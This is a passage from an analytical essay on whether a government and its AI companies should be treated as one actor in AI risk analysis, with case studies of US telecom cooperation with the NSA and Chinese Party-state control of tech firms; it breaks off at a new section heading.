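# Should a government and its AI companies be treated as one actor when judging the danger of powerful AI?

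## What it means to count a government and its AI companies as one actor

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China has several of its own. Governments buy from these companies, regulate them, subsidise them and sue them, often all in the same year. Anyone who studies how powerful AI could do harm has to list who might misuse it, and decide whether to count the US government and OpenAI as one actor or two.

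Whether to count a government and its AI companies as one actor matters because separate actors can check each other. Officials can forbid what a company wants to do, and a company can decline to build what officials want. An analyst who counts them separately will usually treat this as a safeguard, and will understate the danger if in practice they act together. An analyst who counts them as one when they can in fact refuse each other will miss the chance to make refusal easier, and may mistake an ordinary product launch for an act of state.

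### What counts as an actor

In a glossary entry for people who assess security risks, the US standards agency NIST defines an adversary as a "person, group, organization, or government" that does harm or intends to. A government and a company with a common intent could presumably count as one "group", but NIST gives no rule for deciding when they do.

Writers on AI policy mostly assume an answer to this question instead of arguing for one. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, divide society into People, the State and Enterprises, add advanced AI systems as a fourth actor, and propose checks and balances among the four. They confine the argument to liberal democracies with market economies, because checks and balances need institutions that can distribute power. That limit is sensible, but it means their scheme assumes that the State and Enterprises are separate,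 so it cannot be evidence that they are.

It is doubtful that even a government alone counts as one actor. The political scientist Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the classic statement of this doubt, criticises the habit of explaining foreign affairs as if nations chose their actions the way a person does. Doing so requires the strong assumption that a nation has one set of goals, sees one set of options, and makes one estimate of what each option would bring. Allison's example was the Soviet Union building missile defences while its relations with the United States were improving. The US president called this a paradox, but it is one only if a single mind decided both.

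Allison compared the analyst to someone who watches chess moves appear on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The viewer would naturally assume that one player is following a plan. After several games, the viewer might instead suspect a loose alliance whose members each move their own pieces by routine, or several players who bargain over the moves. Bargaining might lead black to lose a knight for no gain except that the black rook now matters more. Allison built one model of government on organisational routine and another on internal bargaining.

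Allison did not want to abolish the single-mind assumption, which he called a productive shorthand for many purposes. His alternative models have drawn more criticism than his objection to that assumption. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need "substantial reformulation". The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the revised edition of Allison's book still failed to explain the crisis. Neither criticism supports the idea that a government has one mind.

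An AI company can be close to one part of a government and at odds with another. In *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a report for the British think tank Common Wealth, the economist Cecilia Rikap writes that under President Biden the Federal Trade Commission stepped up antitrust action against the large technology companies while the Defense Department relied increasingly on their cloud services. So there may be no single answer to whether a company sides with the government. It is more useful to ask whether treating the two as one actor gives the right predictions about a particular danger.

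### Three models and one example

Suppose an interior ministry wants the names of people who are using a popular chatbot to plan a protest. It offers the chatbot's maker $10 million a year for a list worth $20 million to the ministry. Searching the conversations costs the company $3 million. Each year there is also a one-in-five chance that the arrangement becomes public and the company loses customers worth $30 million, which is an expected loss of $6 million.

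The *one-actor model* treats a government and the companies it works with as a single decision-maker with one set of aims. The $10 million fee doesn't count, because it only moves money within the pair. Their combined gain is 20 − 3 − 6, or $11 million, so the analyst predicts that they will make the list, regardless of who had the idea or who pays whom.

In the *principal-agent model*, one side (the principal) gives instructions and the other (the agent) carries them out, with its own interests and private knowledge. The company makes a profit of $1 million if it does the job properly (10 − 3 − 6). It makes $4 million if it skips the search and sends over names picked more or less at random, and the ministry will struggle to notice because only the company can see the conversations. An analyst using this model expects poor lists, suspicious officials and demands for audits. The analyst also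 expects police visits to people who planned nothing, a harm that the one-actor model leaves out. A firm can also be the principal, as when it pays for a politician's campaign and expects a law in return.

The *coalition model* treats a government and its AI companies as separate parties that cooperate only while both benefit. Suppose journalists begin to ask questions and the chance of exposure doubles to two in five. The company's expected loss from exposure is now $12 million, so it would lose $5 million a year on the deal, and it pulls out. The ministry can keep it in by raising the fee above $15 million, and has reason to, because the list is still worth $20 million to the ministry.

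On the one-actor model, the pair still gains $5 million after the journalists arrive (20 − 3 − 12), so the model predicts that they make the list. The coalition makes it too once the ministry raises the fee. A coalition behaves as a single actor would when the two sides can renegotiate freely and each knows the other's costs. The two models give different predictions when something blocks the bargain, such as a fixed budget, a law against the payment, a founder who objects to the work at any price, or staff who refuse to do it. Staff resistance had this effect at Google, where employees made public a Pentagon contract called Project Maven and their criticism pushed the company out of it in 2018. By 2025, Rikap notes, Google was publicly advertising its defence contracts, which shows that a coalition can re-form after it breaks.

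### How two parties come to act together

What would pull a government and a company apart depends on what brought them together, and four routes come up repeatedly in the literature.

In *regulatory capture*, a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that anyone alleging capture has to offer a model of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the move and acted strongly enough to explain a good part of it. Rules that merely happen to suit an industry do not qualify. They think people diagnose capture far too readily, and their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the new federal railroad commission alone because it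 would in time come round to the railroads' view. Generations of writers have cited the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that one lawyer with an interest in the matter expected it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would do better to scrap or replace it. Only strong capture comes close to making a government and its companies one actor. For AI, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a looser definition, in which industry co-opts regulation to put private welfare above public welfare. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in news articles. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports 27 established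 patterns of corporate capture, many familiar from tobacco, drugs and oil. News articles are good evidence that companies tried to influence policy. Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that policy would have been different without that pressure, and news articles are weaker evidence of that.

*Dependence* can develop without that kind of push. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) describes a loop in which an agency outsources a task because a company does it better, then loses the ability to do the task itself. This gives the company political leverage, which it uses to win the next round of outsourcing. The paper distinguishes privatisation, in which companies take over tasks, from state capture, in which they take over decisions. Its historical contrast is the United Fruit Company, which ran railways, ports and communications in Central America and served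 as an arm of US strategy there. Washington now needs cloud companies to run its own offices, which it never needed United Fruit to do. Rikap points out that the US Air Force's satellite control system runs on Amazon's cloud. Because customers cannot see inside cloud services, the officers who use them learn little about how they work.

The dependence is lopsided, at least financially. Microsoft's 153 active Defense Department contracts in the 2025 fiscal year had a total value of a little over $1.5 billion, against company revenue of $281.7 billion in 2024. A supplier in that position could afford to lose the customer, but it still wants things that only a government can give, such as electricity supply for data centres and protection from foreign regulators. The value of its contracts therefore understates how much it has to lose.

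*Compulsion* is simpler. The state gives an order and the company obeys, whether or not it agrees. When the US government imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, Microsoft suspended the email account of the prosecutor who was investigating Israel. According to Rikap, it did so because an executive order required it. In China, a standing rule requires AI companies to align what their chatbots write with "core socialist values". Compelled action looks the same from outside as willing action, but a compelled company has a motive to delay, litigate, or do the minimum.

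*Collusion* is cooperation between two parties, often hidden, at the expense of others. Both sides know what they are doing, which need not be true of capture. *Both eyes open* (2023) examines the risk of collusion in "regulatory markets", where governments set the goals and leave private parties to work out the technical means. Hadfield and Clark (2023) developed this proposal for AI in *Regulatory Markets*. People qualified to work for a regulator often come from the industry and know their counterparts there. If being first to market with a new AI capability is valuable enough, a company can offer a regulator more for its approval than the government could offer for vigilance. *Both eyes open* suggests having many regulators, since even a rich company would find it hard to collude with most of them. The paper also calls for formal tests to detect collusion in the AI market, a sign that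 little is known about its extent.

### Harms that belong to both sides

In the late 1980s, criminologists faced a version of the same problem. Some studied crimes by companies and others studied crimes by states, but certain disasters fitted neither category. In *State-Corporate Crime and Criminological Inquiry*, Michalowski and Kramer describe coining the term *state-corporate crime* for harms that are the "collective product" of a state agency and a business acting together, and that neither would have caused alone.

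Their first case was the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather. Managers at NASA, the space agency, objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle probably would not have launched that morning if NASA had not applied pressure or if Thiokol had not complied. The second case was a fire in 1991 at a chicken processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, which killed 25 workers and injured 49. The state had underfunded its workplace safety inspectorate and cultivated a climate friendly to business and hostile to regulation. The company ran a deadly plant under those conditions, though nobody in government had asked it for anything.

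The definition had to change to cover the Hamlet case. The original wording required a political institution and an economic one to pursue a goal "in direct cooperation". The revised wording requires only that each institution's policies or practices reinforce the other's. Michalowski and Kramer accordingly distinguish *state-initiated* corporate crime, in which companies do wrong at the government's direction or with its tacit approval, from *state-facilitated* corporate crime, in which regulators fail to restrain them. Regulators may fail because they collude with the industry, or because they share a goal with it that strict enforcement would hinder.

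The concept is weak as a basis for assigning blame. Most of the cases filed under it broke no criminal law, as its inventors acknowledge, and the revised definition is loose enough to cover nearly any industrial accident that follows a budget cut. It is still useful for deciding whether to count a government and its companies as one actor, because it lets an analyst attribute a harm to both without claiming that they had one mind. NASA and Thiokol, for example, were separate organisations that disagreed on the eve of the launch, but their disagreement did not prevent the deaths.

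### Fusion, frenemies and a four-way scheme

Among recent writers, the political scientist Ian Bremmer comes closest to the one-actor model in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. In 2021 he had argued that large technology companies were becoming powers in their own right and rivals to states. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, replied curtly in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*. By 2025 Bremmer thought the rivalry was giving way to something worse, a merger of state and technology power into a "hybrid Leviathan" in which public institutions serve the aims of a narrow technical elite. In China the merger instead makes companies serve the Communist Party, but he sees the two systems converging in practice because the public in both loses the ability to hold power to account.

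Bremmer's own evidence for fusion is mixed. In his most vivid story, Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. When Ukraine later asked for coverage near Crimea to support a drone attack on Russian ships, Musk refused, and on Bremmer's telling the Pentagon could not change his mind, so the company was acting against the wishes of two governments. The case for fusion rests on what came after. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024, then received sweeping authority over federal agencies while he still controlled his companies. When one man acts for both the government and the company, nobody is left to refuse him. But this is evidence about one man, and his alliance with the president soured. Bremmer also suggests, as a conjecture, that confidential government data may be feeding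 Musk's AI company.

Rikap draws a different conclusion from Musk's quarrel with the administration. The ties between Washington and the large technology companies grew tighter anyway, so in her view the arrangement cannot have depended on him. She calls it a coalition of "frenemies" in which each side makes concessions. The companies accept some defeats in court and some expensive settlements. Amazon agreed to a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds over the way it had signed customers up to its Prime service, and Google paid $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit over YouTube's blocking of Trump's account. In return, the president threatens tariffs against countries that tax or regulate American technology firms. The government, meanwhile, increasingly relies on systems it does not understand. Rikap expects the coalition to break if one side becomes strong enough to stop making concessions.

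Rikap borrows a distinction from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, by way of the economic historian Giovanni Arrighi, that helps in deciding whether to count a government and its companies as one actor. Distributive power is zero-sum, so what one party gains the other loses. Collective power is what two parties gain over outsiders by cooperating. The US government and its technology companies can fight hard over distributive power while they build up collective power, and their infighting matters little to a country facing a tariff threat. The term "frenemies" fits almost any relationship, because both cooperation and conflict count as evidence for it. Rikap's account becomes testable only where she specifies what would end the coalition, and she says less about that than about the rest.

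Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, wanted a vocabulary for the whole range. They complain that scholars usually present states and AI companies as adversaries in a zero-sum fight, and sort the possibilities by who acts and with what effect on the other. Each cell gets political, economic and technical mechanisms and one case:

| | Strengthens the other side | Weakens the other side |
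|---|---|---|
| The state acts | The second Trump administration removes AI rules and backs new data centres | The European Union fines platforms up to 6% of turnover |
| A company acts | DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, censors its chatbot and supplies state services | Meta's platforms carry Russian interference in US elections |

The scheme shows clearly that cooperation and conflict coexist, and it describes any given year better than either "rivals" or "partners" does. Singh and Reuel acknowledge three limits. They don't measure how much power shifts, they often cannot tell whether a company means to weaken a state, and they leave out later effects, such as a government that gains a surveillance tool today and cannot govern without its supplier ten years later. The Meta case shows why intent is hard to judge, because Russia carried out the interference and Meta mainly supplied the means.

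More fundamentally, the grid cannot show that a state and a company are one actor, because every cell puts the state on one side and the company on the other. It sorts single acts, but whether the two are one actor depends on what happens over a series of acts. Even single acts can be hard to sort. Singh and Reuel describe Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project, in one place as an investment by the US Department of Energy and in another as a public-private partnership among OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

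### Four tests

These positions can be checked only case by case, by asking four questions that an outsider might be able to answer.

One test is whether either side can refuse the other. The best evidence is past refusals that held, such as Musk's over Crimea. A formal right to refuse counts for less, because the consequences of using it may be ruinous. When Anthropic tried to limit military use of its models, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from certain government work. The test applies to the government too, since a government that cannot run its own offices without a supplier has lost much of its ability to refuse that supplier.

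*Replacement* is whether another supplier steps in when one refuses. Project Maven went on without Google. If three companies can do a job and one declines, the refusal may delay the work or raise its price, but the official who wanted it still gets it done. A government with several interchangeable suppliers can therefore be in nearly the position of a single actor, even though each supplier is free to refuse. This is easy to miss in the models of the previous sections, which all have one government and one company.

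*Gain and cost* refers to who profits and who is harmed. In the example of the ministry and the chatbot, the calculations include only the ministry's and the company's figures. The losses of the people on the list are set at zero, and the deal goes ahead on all three models. When two parties share the gains and a third is harmed, disagreements between the two are likely to be about price.

*Redress* means that people who are harmed can hold someone to account, through a court, an election or the press, or by taking their custom elsewhere. Joint action makes this harder. Späth and Molinero Junior observe that a government must usually justify its secrecy, on grounds such as national security, whereas a company can routinely claim commercial confidentiality. Work that passes from one to the other can therefore be kept secret on both grounds. Each side can also blame the other. Michalowski and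 Kramer describe how long chains of command let leaders deny that they ordered the harm at the end of the chain, and a chain that runs through two organisations is longer.

A single case is rarely relevant to all four. A cancelled contract can provide a lot of evidence about refusal and replacement but almost none about redress, because the people the contract affected may never have known about it.

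## American phone and internet companies and the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Much of the world's phone and internet traffic crosses American soil on cables that private companies own, so the agency depends on those companies for much of its work. Leaks and lawsuits have made the companies' work for the NSA after September 2001 the best documented case of a state and its companies running an information system together.

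The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required the government to get an order from a secret court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to skip that step when it suspected that a call or email with one end abroad was linked to al-Qaeda. The NSA also began to collect metadata in bulk, which shows who contacted whom and when, but not the contents.

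### The volunteers

Most of what the public knows about the companies' side comes from a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. It refers to the companies by letter. Before the president signed the authorisation, staff at Companies A and B contacted the agency to ask "what can we do to help?" Company B offered call records, and the NSA, which had no authority to accept them, suggested trying the FBI. After the authorisation, NSA officials met A, B and a third firm, Company C, and told each that taking part was voluntary. All three agreed within days. Together they had access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States. Officially, none of them knew that the others had joined.

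ProPublica and the New York Times later matched the market shares in the draft to real companies. Their 2015 investigation, published in Scientific American as *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"*, identifies the two largest partners as AT&T and MCI, which Verizon bought in 2006. AT&T put surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its internet hubs and helped the NSA carry out a secret court order to wiretap the United Nations headquarters, an AT&T customer. The NSA spent $188.9 million on the partnership in 2011. In one internal document, the NSA reminded officials to be polite when visiting AT&T because "this is a partnership, not a contractual relationship."

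The NSA chose which phone numbers and email addresses to target. The companies often ran the equipment and filtered the traffic themselves, so new instructions sometimes took effect late. This roughly fits the principal-agent model, with the companies as unusually eager agents. The NSA depended on the companies too. General Keith Alexander, who became NSA director in 2005, thought losing Companies A and B would do irrevocable damage to American signals intelligence.

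The strongest early refusal came from inside the government, where Justice Department lawyers concluded in March 2004 that the bulk collection of internet metadata was illegal. The White House counsel signed that month's authorisation in place of the attorney general, and eight days later the president withdrew the authority for that collection. By July a court order had given the NSA essentially the same power, but it limited which data links the agency could use and how many people could see the results.

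### The companies that said no

In 2006 USA Today reported that Qwest, a Denver phone company, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, said that Nacchio had turned the agency down because it had no warrant and did not want to seek one. Nacchio later claimed, while fighting insider trading charges, that the government had punished Qwest by withholding classified contracts. A jury convicted him in 2007, and his claim about the contracts remains unproven.

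The inspector general's draft describes a "Company E" that may have been Qwest. In early 2002 the NSA asked Company E for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, where Qwest was the local phone company. Company E's chief executive agreed to help, but its general counsel decided against it after talks that continued into 2003. If Company E was Qwest, the draft does not fit Nacchio's account very well.

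Legal concerns also kept other companies out of the programme. Company F, an internet provider, refused because it feared being liable to its customers. Company G's general counsel wanted an outside legal opinion, and the NSA dropped its request because it thought the risk of telling more people about the secret outweighed the value of the company's help. These losses did little damage to the programme and, in terms of the replacement test, the agency hardly needed to replace the companies, because it already had access to most international calls.

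But legal worries changed the terms on which the willing companies took part. In 2003, Company C asked for a written opinion from the attorney general and an instruction to comply, and received both in a letter. After the New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005, one provider no longer wanted to supply call records without a court order. The NSA obtained one in May 2006. The order gave the company legal cover and the agency essentially the power it already had, but fewer people could see the records, and the Justice Department supervised their use somewhat more closely. The company's customers were not told about these changes.

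### Yahoo in the secret court

In 2007 Congress passed a temporary law, the Protect America Act, that authorized much of this. The government could now send a company a *directive*, an order to hand over the communications of people abroad without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo refused to comply and argued before the secret court that the directives violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches.

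The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. The government then asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate, refusing to comply for twelve weeks would have cost Yahoo about $7.2 billion, roughly its revenue for the year. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August. When the appeal court published its opinion, it blacked out Yahoo's name, so for the next four years other companies could not tell who had fought the case.

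Yahoo could refuse only until the court ruled. Qwest had more freedom in 2001, when the NSA was asking for voluntary help that the law did not clearly allow. Legalising the programme made it more accountable to judges but also took away the companies' choice to refuse.

### The 2008 immunity and *Hepting v. AT&T*

In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Its main witness, a retired AT&T technician named Mark Klein, said the NSA had equipped a secret room at AT&T's San Francisco premises to copy internet traffic. The government argued that the case would expose state secrets, but Judge Vaughn Walker refused that July to dismiss it. Dozens of similar suits followed. One of the statutes involved sets minimum damages of $1,000 a person, so a class of a million customers could have claimed $1 billion.

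The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 ended these suits. It required courts to dismiss a case against a company if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was lawful, even if the surveillance was in fact unlawful. The companies already had such requests, because the NSA had sent its partners 147 letters between 2001 and 2006. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and the related suits in 2009, an appeal court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

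Supporters of immunity reasonably argued that the companies had acted in an emergency on the word of the attorney general and had no way to check a classified legal opinion. Making them pay for the government's mistake seemed unfair, and might make them hesitate the next time. But fear of lawsuits was the main reason any company had hesitated the first time. Company F had stayed out because of it, and Company C had demanded a letter. A law that removes this fear whether or not a company behaved well makes the next request easier to accept.

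Congress could have protected the companies without cancelling the customers' claims. Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed making the government the defendant instead, so that taxpayers would have paid for any wrongdoing, but the Senate voted this down. Customers could still sue the government separately, but secrecy hindered those suits. In 2015 a federal judge dismissed key parts of one after the Obama administration argued that discussing its work with phone companies would reveal state secrets.

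The people whose calls and emails the NSA had collected were therefore left to bear the losses. In the earlier example of the ministry and the chatbot, the risk of exposure made the company expensive to buy. Immunity removes the legal part of that risk but does not reduce the losses of the people on the list.

### When a company counts legally as the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a customer who wants to invoke it against AT&T must show that AT&T was acting as the government. Courts decide this under the *state-action doctrine*.

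A company's conduct counts as the government's if the government compels or strongly encourages it, if the two carry it out jointly, or if the company performs a function that has traditionally belonged to the state alone. Being large, regulated or a monopoly is not enough. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a heavily regulated electricity company was not acting as the state when it cut off a customer. The closest precedent for surveillance is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which federal rules allowed private railways to drug-test their staff but did not require it. The Court still treated the tests as government searches, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them done, and wanted to see the results.

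On that reasoning, AT&T's work for the NSA looks very much like a government search. The plaintiffs in *Hepting* argued that AT&T had acted as the government's agent, but the immunity law ended the case before any court made a final ruling on that claim.

The doctrine in effect lets courts treat a company and the government as one actor, but only for particular acts. AT&T acts as a private company when it logs a call for billing, but may be treated as the government when it copies the log for the NSA. Someone who shows that a company acted for the government can still lose the case. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had a phone company record the numbers dialled from a suspect's home. The Supreme Court assumed that the company had acted for the police but still ruled against the suspect, reasoning that people who dial a number have already given it to the phone company. The government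 later relied on this case to defend its bulk collection of call records.

The doctrine is also little help when a company gathers data for its own purposes and then sells it. US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers without a warrant, as Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains. Officials and brokers need no common plan beyond the sale itself. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compares these purchases to a police officer paying a landlord to enter a tenant's flat.

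### The 2013 leak and the companies' encryption

In June 2013 newspapers published documents from Snowden about PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails, files and chats from nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. One slide described collection "directly from the servers", which suggested that the agency could take data without going through the companies. The companies denied this. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that the government instead sends a company an email address or other identifier, and the company must return the communications linked to it.

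In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, from the same documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart had been tapping the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. This is hard to explain with the one-actor model, because the government was secretly taking data from Google's cables even though it could already order Google to hand over a foreigner's account.

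Google had already started to encrypt those links and now sped up the work. Yahoo and Microsoft announced similar plans. All three companies had foreign customers they wanted to keep. Encrypting the links stops an outsider who taps the cable from reading the data, but Google still holds the keys, so it can comply with a directive. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read the message. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that a provider cannot hand over content it cannot decrypt, though it may still hold account details and connection records.

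The phone companies were less vocal than the internet companies. Verizon challenged an order for bulk phone records in 2014 and lost. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. The companies kept the records, and the government could query them with a court's approval.

### Section 702 at the end of 2026

The 2008 law that gave the companies immunity also created Section 702 of FISA, a lasting replacement for the Protect America Act. Each year the government asks the secret court to approve its general procedures, then sends directives to the companies. The targets must be foreigners abroad, but the NSA also collects the messages Americans exchange with them. According to its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counted 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024.

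The FBI searched this data with 7,413 terms connected to Americans in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. That count may be too low. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical article in Homeland Security Newswire, reports that agencies had used filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging the searches, according to a still unpublished ruling by the secret court.

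Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had voted 235–191 in April to renew it, but in June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Collection has continued because the court approved a year's surveillance on 17 March, and the law lets existing approvals remain in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must obey their directives until 17 March 2027 and still have immunity when they do. Yahoo's case is one reason to expect this to hold, because the Protect America Act expired while Yahoo was in court and the judges ruled that directives issued under it remained binding.

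Some members of Congress nevertheless worried that companies would go to court and stop supplying data while they waited for a ruling. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on Section 702 surveillance, argued in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) that companies had "zero incentive" to stop, since they face fines of at least $250,000 a day if they refuse and no liability if they comply. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, which supports the Brennan Center's view. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began to refuse.

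By early December Congress had not renewed the law. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress met in January, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics opposed renewal without major reforms. According to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026), supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, but that bill was in trouble over the Iran war and its cost. Without a renewal, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after March.

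More than two dozen groups want the FBI to have to get a warrant before it searches for Americans' messages. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, they say that AI has made it cheaper and easier to compile and analyse Americans' data at scale. A similar concern lay behind the limits Anthropic sought on domestic surveillance. The warrant requirement would not protect foreigners, who are the programme's intended targets and cannot vote for anyone in Congress.

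### How far the programme worked as one actor

The best evidence for treating the government and the companies as one actor is that the collection continued when its legal basis changed. Companies supplied call records first under a president's letter and then under a court order, and the collection of foreigners' messages has now outlasted the statute that authorised it. For someone in Karachi whose emails passed through an American hub, it made no practical difference whether AT&T had volunteered or obeyed an order. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies found that the original programme's effectiveness was unclear, according to a New York Times report in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), a post by Nancy Pelosi's office.

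Still, an analyst who had assumed a single actor in 2001 would have got several things wrong. Some companies stayed out, one that took part pushed for a court to supervise the collection of call records, and the NSA spied on Google. Snowden, who ran neither an agency nor a company, caused the largest change, and all three models leave out people like him and Klein. The coalition model better describes the early years, when the companies could leave and lawsuits gave them a reason to. After 2008 the companies were agents that the law protected if they obeyed and could ruin if they refused. By then the one-actor model gave nearly the same predictions about collection as the agent model.

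Treating the government and the companies as one actor is less useful for understanding what might have limited the programme. Legal liability kept some companies out until Congress removed that liability. For months, Yahoo's lawyers fought an order for data the company held, but they lost. A messaging service that has never held the keys to its users' messages could fully comply with the same order without handing over any readable messages.

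## China's AI companies and the Party-state

Yahoo challenged the NSA's directives in court, though it lost. No Chinese company has publicly fought its own intelligence services in court, which is one reason China is the standard example for the one-actor model. The Party-state, meaning China's government and the Communist Party that directs it, writes the rules, appoints the judges and has Party members on the staff of most large companies. In a common version of the argument, *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it* (Alpert, 2026) claims that the Party and companies such as Tencent and Alibaba have embedded themselves in each other, and that the state guarantees the companies' survival with massive contracts.

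The Party-state has great power over these companies, but a government can control a company without sharing its aims. A government that keeps having to punish its companies presumably has different aims from theirs.

### What officials can do to a company

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep its secrets. American officials often cite it as proof that no Chinese company can refuse, but the text alone doesn't prove this. Another article requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of organisations, and obstruction that falls short of a crime carries a warning or up to 15 days in detention. Yahoo faced fines that were far harsher for a company. In 2018 lawyers for Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, told American regulators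 that Chinese law did not oblige the company to plant back doors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly mattered, because no company could count on a Chinese court to enforce a limit against a security agency. Clarke has the better argument, and it implies that repealing Article 7 would change little.

Party committees give officials access to companies. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more Party members, and by the Party's own count 73% of non-state companies had one at the end of 2017. In state-owned companies, the committee considers major decisions before the board does. In private companies, its formal powers are much weaker, and it is probably most useful to officials as a source of information, which a principal usually lacks about its agent.

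*Special management shares* are small stakes, typically 1%, that carry rights out of proportion to their size. In 2016 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, bought 1% of a Beijing internet company and installed a director who could veto content. In 2021 a fund run by the internet regulator and the finance ministry bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Weibo, a social network. The fund got a board seat at each subsidiary.

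The first phase of China's national semiconductor fund had $21 billion, and local governments' contributions brought the total to $77 billion. Private managers run many of these state funds, and most of the chip companies that receive support do not meet the country's own definition of a state-owned enterprise.

Officials also decide whether a company may list its shares, take foreign capital, send its staff abroad or buy foreign chips. Donald Trump said that Beijing had broadly refused to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 AI chips because "they want to develop their own", according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. If that is right, AI companies are doing without better chips so that Chinese chipmakers have customers. The AI company DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia designed to stay within American export rules and openly sold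 to Chinese buyers. This weakens Alpert's argument that the Nvidia chips DeepSeek used could have reached China only with the Party's cooperation.

### Ant and Alibaba

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing China's banks of a pawnshop mentality and its regulators of holding back innovation. He controlled Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest stock market listing ever. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start.

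Most accounts treat this as punishment for the speech, and the timing supports them. But the regulators also had grounds for concern about Ant's lending. Ant arranged consumer loans that banks funded, and kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so the banks would have borne nearly all the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of such loans. A regulator in another country might have wanted the same rule, but would have found it harder to impose on a company in the week of its listing without having to defend the decision in court.

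In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. Alibaba accepted the fine and published a letter thanking the government. The merchants and Alibaba's rivals stood to gain from the decision. An analyst who treated the government and its companies as one actor would overlook both who paid the fine and why.

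Regulators acted against Ant even though it was working for the state throughout. Its payment app, Alipay, lowered the credit scores of people whom courts had listed as defaulting debtors, and during the pandemic it carried the health codes that people needed to enter shops and trains.

### Companies that try to leave

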